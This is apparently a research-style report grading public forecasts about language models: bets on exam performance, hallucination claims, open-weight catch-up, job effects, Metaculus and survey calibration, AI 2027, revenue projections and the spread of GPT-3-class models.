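Other consultancy forecasts are harder to grade. The IT services company Cognizant commissioned Oxford Economics' *The Impact of Generative AI in the US*, which models three scenarios for how businesses might adopt generative AI over ten years. Most of that period has yet to pass, and if the scenarios have no stated probabilities, any result between the slowest and the fastest will be consistent with the forecast.

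## How did confident public claims about limits, jobs and misuse turn out?

One prominent skeptic's bet about what AI could not do looked lost within three months. Optimists who expected false answers to disappear within a year or two were also wrong. Many of the best-known claims about jobs and misuse had no date or threshold, so nobody can properly judge whether they were accurate.

A claim can be graded only if it has a named speaker, a date and an outcome that other people can check. The best-documented claims of this kind come from both skeptics and optimists, but they are not a random sample, because people remember claims that came from someone famous or turned out strikingly right or wrong. We can use them to study how an argument failed, but not to estimate how often commentators are right.

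### Caplan's exam bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had never lost a public bet, gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it got a D. In January 2023 he bet $500 that AI would not earn top marks on his exams by 2029. Matthew Barnett, who had written one of the Metaculus questions about MATH, took the other side.

In *AI Bet!*, Caplan set out the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five under the grading scale Caplan uses for students. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist.

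Caplan argued mainly from a base rate. He thought at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader objected that someone who always reasons this way will usually be right but will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious. One reader who expected AI to become extremely useful was still unsure about taking Barnett's side, because developers might have no reason to make it good at exams.

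After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, another of Caplan's readers gave it the same midterm. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and would have ranked fourth in the class. The result was public by 6 April 2023, when The Guardian published *This economist won every bet he made on the future*. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

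That expectation implies that Caplan had about an 89% chance of winning the bet. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently, its chance of at least five As in six is 7/64, or about 11%. After seeing GPT-4's score on a single test, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, about what it would be if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam, so he gave it a midterm from a new course, which had no earlier exams to train on. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

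These exams are a rough measure of ability. Caplan knew which answers were GPT-4's, and some readers complained that he took off points when it disagreed with his politics. On the first exam, GPT-4 did best on the two questions about what an author had argued, getting full marks on both. It got only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply and demand question about how mechanics' wages change when licensing reduces their number. But the bet is about grades, and Caplan's forecast for those was at least six years too slow.

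The bet stays open until 2029 because Caplan did not concede. Traders on Manifold later gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

### Marcus's predictions for GPT-4

Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, was more careful about what he ruled out. On 25 December 2022 he published seven "dark predictions" in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He also guaranteed that GPT-4 would amaze people and eclipse ChatGPT. He knew several people who had tried it, and all were impressed.

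| Prediction about GPT-4 | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It would make foolish errors that are hard to anticipate | It failed the Monty Fall puzzle in all 17 trials that two Manifold commenters reported | Right |
| It would solve many old benchmark problems but still reason unreliably | It set the MMLU record, but failed Caplan's question on mechanics' wages | Right |
| It would often state falsehoods fluently | Sam Altman said in June 2023 that he hardly trusted ChatGPT's answers | Right |
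| Programmers could not reliably connect its output to other software | Microsoft built it into Bing, and it did well on MATH with a tool for running code | Mostly wrong |
| It would not be a general intelligence able to take on any task | Metaculus users were still waiting for a "weakly general" system in 2026 | Right |
| Nobody would have made it reliably helpful, harmless and truthful | Its false answers alone are enough to settle this | Right |
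| The field would move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques | Marcus allowed up to ten years | Too early to grade |

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his list of predictions had largely held true for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He later republished the list with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4" and few other changes, and wrote that he had been "right on the money".

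That is fair for most of the list, though he was too generous about the fourth prediction. Marcus had specifically expected trouble for people who connected GPT-4 to databases or built virtual assistants with it, but companies were soon selling such products. A defender could say that the connection was still not reliable, because programmers had to check GPT-4's output.

His predictions were safe partly because they had no thresholds. Depending on the reader, false answers could "still be common" at a rate of 40% or 2%. He also didn't predict how much better GPT-4 would be, so someone could have accepted all seven predictions and still been astonished by its exam results.

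Predictions that both sides expect to come true are also weak evidence for either. Suppose a skeptic gives such a prediction a 95% chance and an optimist gives it 90%. If it comes true, the odds on the skeptic's view should rise by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five independent successes of this kind would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. Caplan's forecast was much more informative because he thought an early A was unlikely and many of his critics did not.

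### Would false answers disappear?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. At a university in New Delhi in June 2023, a computer scientist asked Altman what OpenAI would do about hallucinations. Altman thought it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get to a "much, much better place", and that by then people would no longer be talking about the problem. Two years from then was June 2025. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …* (O'Brien, 2023) reported the exchange alongside several other forecasts.

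Other optimists expected faster progress. Marcus told The Jakarta Post (2025) that in 2023 the investor Reid Hoffman had offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months. This is an opponent's recollection, so the wording may not be exact. In April 2024 a former Google researcher predicted that the problem could be solved within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024).

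Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable", because language models are built to produce plausible text, not to check whether it is true. Shane Orlick, president of the writing software company Jasper AI, took a position between hers and Altman's. He doubted that the models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving.

Measurements from 2026 show that hallucinations had not gone away. *HalluHard* (2026) introduced a test of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Each one starts with a difficult question, and a second model then asks two follow-ups. An automated judge looks up the sources that the tested model cites and reads them in full. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these average hallucination rates:

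| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The test is deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried questions closer to those ordinary people ask, such as whether voters need identification. It asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established myths.

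But their mistakes were hard to spot. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 recorded up to 1 August. The arithmetic was correct, but the answer of 12,210 wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Some chatbots answered a question about football correctly on one day and incorrectly on another. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, was most concerned that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

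Other tests in 2026 found more errors. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated the misinformation, sometimes even after the charity had published a correction. Error rates depend so heavily on the questions asked that no single figure can show whether hallucination is "solved".

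Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucination. He may have been right that it would get much better, but confirming this would require asking models from 2023 and 2025 the same questions. Hallucination rates on *HalluHard* are lower for newer and larger models than for older and smaller ones, as Orlick expected.

Bender was also correct in her most specific prediction, that better models would still fail, probably in obscure cases where readers would find the mistakes harder to notice. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, web search cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 cited wrong or nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. The rate at which it made claims that its source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader can discover an invented source with a quick search, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim. Bender also said that models'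 correct answers are correct "by chance". If she meant ordinary luck, that doesn't fit chatbots that were usually right for ten weeks.

One public forecast was better than most of these claims. At one point, traders on Manifold gave only an 8% chance of a "yes" answer to *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*

### Would everyone get access to dangerous models?

Fears of misuse depended partly on who would be able to run powerful models. Marcus predicted that malicious users would eventually copy much of GPT-4 and remove its safeguards. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the chatbot company Inflection AI, estimated the delay in a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He was "pretty confident" that models with published weights would stay two to three years behind the best ones for at least five years.

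The gap closed much sooner on many tests. By early 2026, according to The Decoder, Chinese open-weight models were usually competitive with the leading models on benchmarks. They did worse on *HalluHard*, which raised suspicions that their developers had aimed for high benchmark scores rather than reliability. The gap Suleyman forecast may therefore have partly persisted in everyday use, but anyone who relied on his forecast would have expected several more years to prepare.

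Suleyman thought that the open models of 2023, such as Llama 2, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe. He worried about models trained with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute, so how quickly open developers caught up matters more to his argument than how people used Llama 2.

He also wanted the largest providers to forbid the use of their models in election campaigns. He said a chatbot should not tell people who it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that this would remove some useful information and that people could still use open models. He was giving advice about a risk and didn't state a probability that AI would disrupt an election, so no election result could show whether he was right. Many warnings about misuse are like this. A precaution against an event with a 5% chance of happening can be sensible even if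 the event never happens.

### Would AI take people's jobs?

*GPTs are GPTs*, a paper from March 2023, estimated which work tasks were exposed to language models, meaning that a model could make them much faster to do. The estimates describe capability, though they are easy to mistake for a forecast of job losses.

If half of an accountant's working time goes to exposed tasks, and a language model halves the time they take, the accountant needs 25% less time for each client. The firm could then employ a quarter fewer accountants. But if it lowered its prices and attracted a third more clients, it would need as many as before. The exposure figure is the same in both cases, so a forecast of job losses also has to predict how many firms will use the technology, what they will do with the time it saves, and how customers will respond.

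Fortune (2024) wrote that a McKinsey study had "found" that nearly 12 million Americans would need to switch jobs by 2030 as AI took over their roles. This was a projection, and switching jobs is different from becoming unemployed. The same article cited research by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which expected most AI systems to complement workers. It also quoted Suleyman's warning that AI would replace labor over the long term. That warning can't be graded because it has no date.

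In January 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, predicted that AI would disappoint everyone that year. He expected "so-so automation", which takes jobs from workers without the large productivity gains that its supporters had promised.

The four-country survey of executives suggests he was right about productivity, but most of the executives reported no effect on employment, which counts against his prediction about jobs.

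Averages across firms can hide losses among particular workers, and the evidence on young people is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

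The Canadian result shows why a decline in jobs exposed to AI doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. If hiring of young people is falling everywhere, some of the decline in exposed jobs has another cause. The evidence so far contradicts forecasts of rapid, general job loss, but it is consistent with AI making it harder for some young people to start a career.

### How the choice of claims affects the result

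A well-chosen example can make either skeptics or optimists look wrong. Optimists often cite Caplan's exam. But in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a University of Rochester economist described giving GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. It scored 4 out of 90, and the older ChatGPT had scored zero. GPT-4 had scored 74 on Caplan's second exam, also marked out of 90. Both tests covered undergraduate economics, and both graders marked written answers to their own questions.

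The choice of bet affects how a forecaster's record looks just as much. Barnett's wager with Caplan makes him look like a farsighted optimist, but he had earlier bet on slow progress. He and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen by the start of 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, these included scoring above 80% on every MMLU subject, scoring above 90% on MATH without a calculator, and using hardware worth $1 billion for a single training run. Both men conceded and paid. One of them explained that his expected dates had been too late, and that he had not noticed they would lose unless progress slowed a great deal from past trends.

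How well calibrated Suleyman looks in his 80,000 Hours interview depends on which forecast is quoted. He said that a training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away, and nothing publicly known contradicts him so far. He also said that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. The most expensive known run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. By his own estimate, each new generation of chips provides two to three times as much compute per dollar, so two generations would bring the increase in compute to at most about 90-fold. His second forecast was therefore too high by a factor of more than ten.

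## Which errors recur in forecasts of language models?

The best-known forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were too low, but larger collections of forecasts don't show that forecasters consistently underestimate progress. Before GPT-4, forecasters overestimated some kinds of AI progress and underestimated others, and in 2025 a crowd of AI enthusiasts predicted most benchmark scores well but revenue badly. Several narrower errors do recur.

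### Do forecasters simply underestimate AI?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as technology companies' market values. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto compared those answers with Metaculus' forecasts at the time each question closed.

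Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. These errors fit the view that AI improves quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto saw problems with that interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also resolved before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

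Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and questions with more forecasters did not score better. Forecasts about two years ahead did about as well as those less than a year ahead. Despite the prizes, the average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The questions may have been unusually hard, or the prizes may not have attracted much effort.

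An earlier analysis found weak signs of the opposite bias. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. Dillon considered the evidence weak because a slow period for AI would affect many of the questions at once.

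Six of the seven date questions that had resolved in Dillon's sample did so earlier than forecasters expected. This is not good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, because most of the 41 date questions were about distant events, which could only have resolved by 2021 if they came early. Dillon therefore also checked which events forecasters had expected by then. They had given 11 events at least a 25% chance, and their probabilities implied that at least five or six of these would have happened, but four had.

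AI questions seem harder to forecast than most. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Metaculus community on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Always answering 36.5%, the average outcome for the AI questions, would have scored slightly better, at 0.232, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

Metaculus replied that Grilo's figure covered only some of its AI questions, and reported a Brier score of 0.207 for a larger set of 64. It also argued that a calibrated forecaster can get a mediocre score. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to events that happen 30% of the time gets an average score of 0.21. When Metaculus simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The argument about calibration is correct,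 although Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts.

### Two sets of forecasts from 2025

Later forecasts show which errors persisted. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would be at the end of the year. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, to analyze the answers.

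| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
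| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% beside it probably refers to the lower figure.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, a forecast of no change would have missed by 26 to 48 points, while the median forecasts missed by 1 to 20. This comparison slightly overstates the forecasters' skill, because most of them answered after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. For them, a forecast of no change on SWE-bench would have missed by nine points, only slightly more than the median forecast's seven.

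Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success in forecasting benchmark results therefore doesn't show that the kinds of people who entered the 2021 contest had become better forecasters.

The second set comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company rose in value from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so its rise took about three times as long.

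Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. They averaged the predictions within each category first, so that compute would not dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped some old predictions, graded newer ones and raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. *AI 2027* described much faster progress than most people expected, so even 65% of its pace was fast.

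### Extending a flat record

Forecasters who assume that flat benchmark scores will stay flat can predict far too little progress if few capable teams have tried the test, as the Hypermind entrants did with MATH. A lack of attempts can also make forecasts too high. Dillon found that forecasters sometimes expected a score to rise when it did not, apparently because nobody had attempted the task.

Some people were still making this error in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 40 benchmarks. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that the index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, while people kept predicting that progress was about to stall. Wiblin himself researched a video on why experts had become more pessimistic about AI, but by the time he published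 it, new coding agents had changed many of their minds.

In the 2025 survey, some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts wrote that the test looked hard, but did not extend the trend in its scores. On FrontierMath, forecasters slightly overreacted to a jump in scores. Within a month of the benchmark's release, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards, so reacting to the jump still made forecasters more accurate.

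### Giving ranges that are too narrow

Dillon's numerical questions show that forecasters can be unbiased and still badly overconfident. Of 16 results, eight implied faster progress than predicted and eight slower. But only two fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect about eight. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. The two results in that range were both counts of papers published on a topic, which change fairly smoothly.

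Prieto found the same problem in the later tournament. Results below the forecast median fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, a result would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Forecasters tend to imagine the causes they know about running a little faster or slower, and leave out causes they haven't thought of. In one of Dillon's examples, demand from bitcoin miners pushed the price of graphics chips far outside the expected range. Metaculus made the problem worse by combining forecasts with a method that makes the crowd's forecast more extreme, on the theory that crowds are too cautious. In a comment on Metaculus' analysis, one of its researchers acknowledged that the crowd was already overconfident on numerical AI questions.

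By 2025 this error had largely disappeared from benchmark forecasts, at least among the survey's respondents. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result. However, this figure rests on only five outcomes, and fewer than half of the respondents gave valid ranges. For revenue, only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result.

### Overlooking a route to progress

Forecasters can underestimate progress by considering only the most obvious way a model could improve. If there are four independent ways, each with a 30% chance of working, a forecaster who considers only one will estimate 30%, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Steinhardt made a smaller version of this mistake when he forgot that larger models usually get more training data too.

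In 2025, some forecasters again overestimated how much a test depended on a particular skill. Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld, a test of computer use, argued that operating a computer requires visual skills, which language models lacked. But a model can do much of the test without using the graphical interface.

The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its internal rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. A model would be rated "high" if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave much better help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that models were unlikely to help experts in this way. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they underestimated how much models would help non-experts.

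Listing many routes to progress can also make a forecast too high. Respondents had good reasons to expect rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, since the problems suited reasoning models, developers competed for high scores, and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI agreed with these reasons and was puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many. *AI 2027* made the same error, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%.

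### Keeping the event a fixed distance away

The 2022 survey of AI researchers showed signs that respondents placed tasks they thought AI would soon be able to do about the same number of years away, regardless of when they were asked.

This error seems to have persisted. In October 2023, researchers expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Another group surveyed at the end of 2024 expected to wait about 29 years, although models had improved a great deal in between. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys.

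The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes and revises its forecasts, moved its dates for advanced AI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that AI had improved at coding faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Revisions in both directions suggest that the forecasters were responding to evidence, though their dates could still be wrong.

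### Treating capability as use

Forecasts of how much a language model will be used tend to be too high when they start from what the model can do, because customers must also want it, trust it and be able to fit it into what they already do.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that within a year a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents that shop for customers, and that spending on advertising by such agents would reach $5 billion. Neither had verifiably happened a year later, according to the *State of AI Report*'s *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). *AI 2027* avoided this error by predicting that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them.

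In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence reported that by August, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while practical organization was only about on schedule. She thought an AI agent should be able to arrange a child's birthday party for 20 guests, because every component seemed to exist, but she couldn't find a case of one doing it. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still clearly out of reach.

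Employers also overestimated job cuts from AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The share expecting a reduction in the coming year nevertheless rose to 39%.

In a related error, respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern because they expected rapid progress to make AI a leading political worry. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses to cause alarm. Lifland and colleagues also found that *AI 2027*'s largest error was its forecast of public concern. They suspected that part of the error came from the poll used to measure concern, which showed no change from a year earlier even though AI seemed much more prominent.

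This error is common but not universal. OpenAI's staff made the opposite error about ChatGPT, and by 2026 US businesses' forecasts of their own AI use were close to their actual use. A business knows its own plans, while an outsider has to infer them from what the technology can do.

### Misjudging money

Revenue forecasts are sensitive to small errors in the growth rate because growth compounds. Revenue that grows 8% a month is about six times as large after two years, but at 12% a month it is about 15 times as large.

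OpenAI's 2022 revenue forecast was too low by a factor of about four, mostly because its starting figure was too low. The 2025 survey had a milder form of the same problem. Its baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, still well below the actual result of $30.4 billion, so the old baseline and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error.

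Misreading annualized revenue as revenue for the year probably explains little of the error. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, only two clearly made this mistake.

These respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they still underestimated its revenue by nearly half. *AI 2027* was more accurate in its forecast for a single company. It predicted that the leading developer would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion.

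Other forecasts about money were too high. In 2023 the *State of AI Report* predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, and later graded this a miss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that annualized AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, a review of his predictions written shortly before the deadline, put the best figure at $60 billion and called this his clearest miss. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad.

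Extending the latest trend is also unreliable. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualized rate of 8,400% over five and a half months of 2026. If revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028. Forecasters have to judge when growth will slow, and they can learn little about that from the record. OpenAI's revenue, for instance, nearly stopped growing in the autumn of 2026 after several years of rapid increases.

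### Do people remember only the famous misses?

This list may be unrepresentative, because it comes from forecasts that became famous for failing. The missed forecast of Minerva's MATH score is retold much more often than the correct forecasts of paper counts. The *State of AI Report* offers a complete record, having graded all 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

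In 22 of the 23 misses, the report predicted something that did not happen in time. The exception was a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would fall. This imbalance mostly reflects the form of the predictions rather than excessive optimism about AI. A list of bold claims about the coming year can show only which events came late or never, because events that nobody predicted don't appear on it. A question about a benchmark score, by contrast, can reveal an error in either direction.

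The one-year deadline also makes some good judgments count as misses. In 2021 the report predicted that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a third center of research on general AI. It graded this a miss in 2022, but a few years later Anthropic was one of the leading developers. The report graded some other predictions generously. It counted its prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated a way to train models of up to 32 trillion.

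Questions about different benchmarks also provide overlapping evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in its survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. If forecast errors on five benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the five questions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The survey's good results on benchmarks could therefore amount to one success, and the failed MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021 to one failure.

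Overconfidence is the error with the broadest support, because Dillon and Prieto both found it on questions about many subjects. Different kinds of forecasters also confused capability with use. The evidence that forecasters overlooked routes to a result comes mainly from individual cases, which are easy to find once the result is known.

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

Combining forecasts is the best-supported way to improve accuracy. In the XPT, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's. Metaculus improved its Brier score on yes-or-no AI questions from 0.207 to 0.182 by giving more weight to people with good records and making the combined forecast more extreme. On numerical questions, however, the same method did slightly worse than the simple community forecast. Prieto's results suggest that adding more than about 25 people improves accuracy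 very little.

A simple base rate is not enough to make a good forecast. In *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023), Grilo tested a rule that predicts the answer to each yes-or-no question from the share of earlier questions in its category that resolved "yes". The rule scored about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%.

The evidence for writing down reasons is less direct, because none of these studies compared forecasters who did so with similar ones who did not. But written reasons help people find their mistakes. Steinhardt could see which source of improvement he had missed only because he had listed the others, and Epoch AI used respondents' explanations to work out why they had underestimated performance on Cybench.

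A forecaster's record is also a better guide to accuracy than their general outlook. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Lifland (2026) reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that members of the AI Futures Project did well overall, with one placing tenth out of 413. The group was especially good at predicting public concern but overestimated progress on some of the benchmarks.

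Leaving room for unknown errors is sensible, but hard to test on a single forecast. Lifland's model in *AI 2027* predicted that a superhuman programmer would arrive in December 2028. He distrusted the model and chose 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked better. By November, after METR's findings about Anthropic, he expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, which made even the model's date look too late.

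## What best predicted which language models were released and used?

Forecasters needed a better guide than capability alone to which models would spread. No controlled study provides one, so the evidence comes from comparing a few models and products, most of which differed in several ways at once. Why developers built and released certain models also needs a separate explanation from why people then used some of them.

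### Who could build a model like GPT-3?

Ben Cottier traced nine models similar to GPT-3 and consulted about 30 experts for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he finished in December 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. No one released the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

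DeepMind published its Gopher paper a year after producing the model, so the public didn't learn about it until 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, just within Cottier's limit for "equally good". Researchers had to apply for its weights.

Cottier concluded that compute was the main barrier and skilled staff the second. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. By 2022, better chips and free software had helped cut the total for OPT-175B to about $6 million. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries on an average project (90% interval: 3 to 81 times). Staffing was a bigger barrier than this ratio suggests, because few people had trained a model of this size. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate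 GPT-3 with donated compute but only reached a model with 20 billion parameters.

Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably larger models would improve. Publicity about GPT-3 therefore sped up development more than any other factor in the cases he studied. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at both companies by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but GPT-3 gave the work an organizational push.

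A forecaster could have used budgets and staff to predict who was able to build such a model, but not when Google would decide to build one. Cottier also could not count the organizations that had the means but never tried, because he mostly studied models that developers completed.

### Did developers become more secretive?

Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. He gave a 65% chance that Google would publish the weights of fewer of its best models. He expected companies to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets as models improved, and to worry more about regulation and misuse.

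The first forecast came true within months. In every case he had studied, the developers had published their training process and the model's design, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and safety.

Outsiders could only guess at GPT-4's size, and their guesses differed widely. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used scaling laws to infer that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters and would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 130 times Epoch AI's later estimate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives 1.8 trillion parameters.

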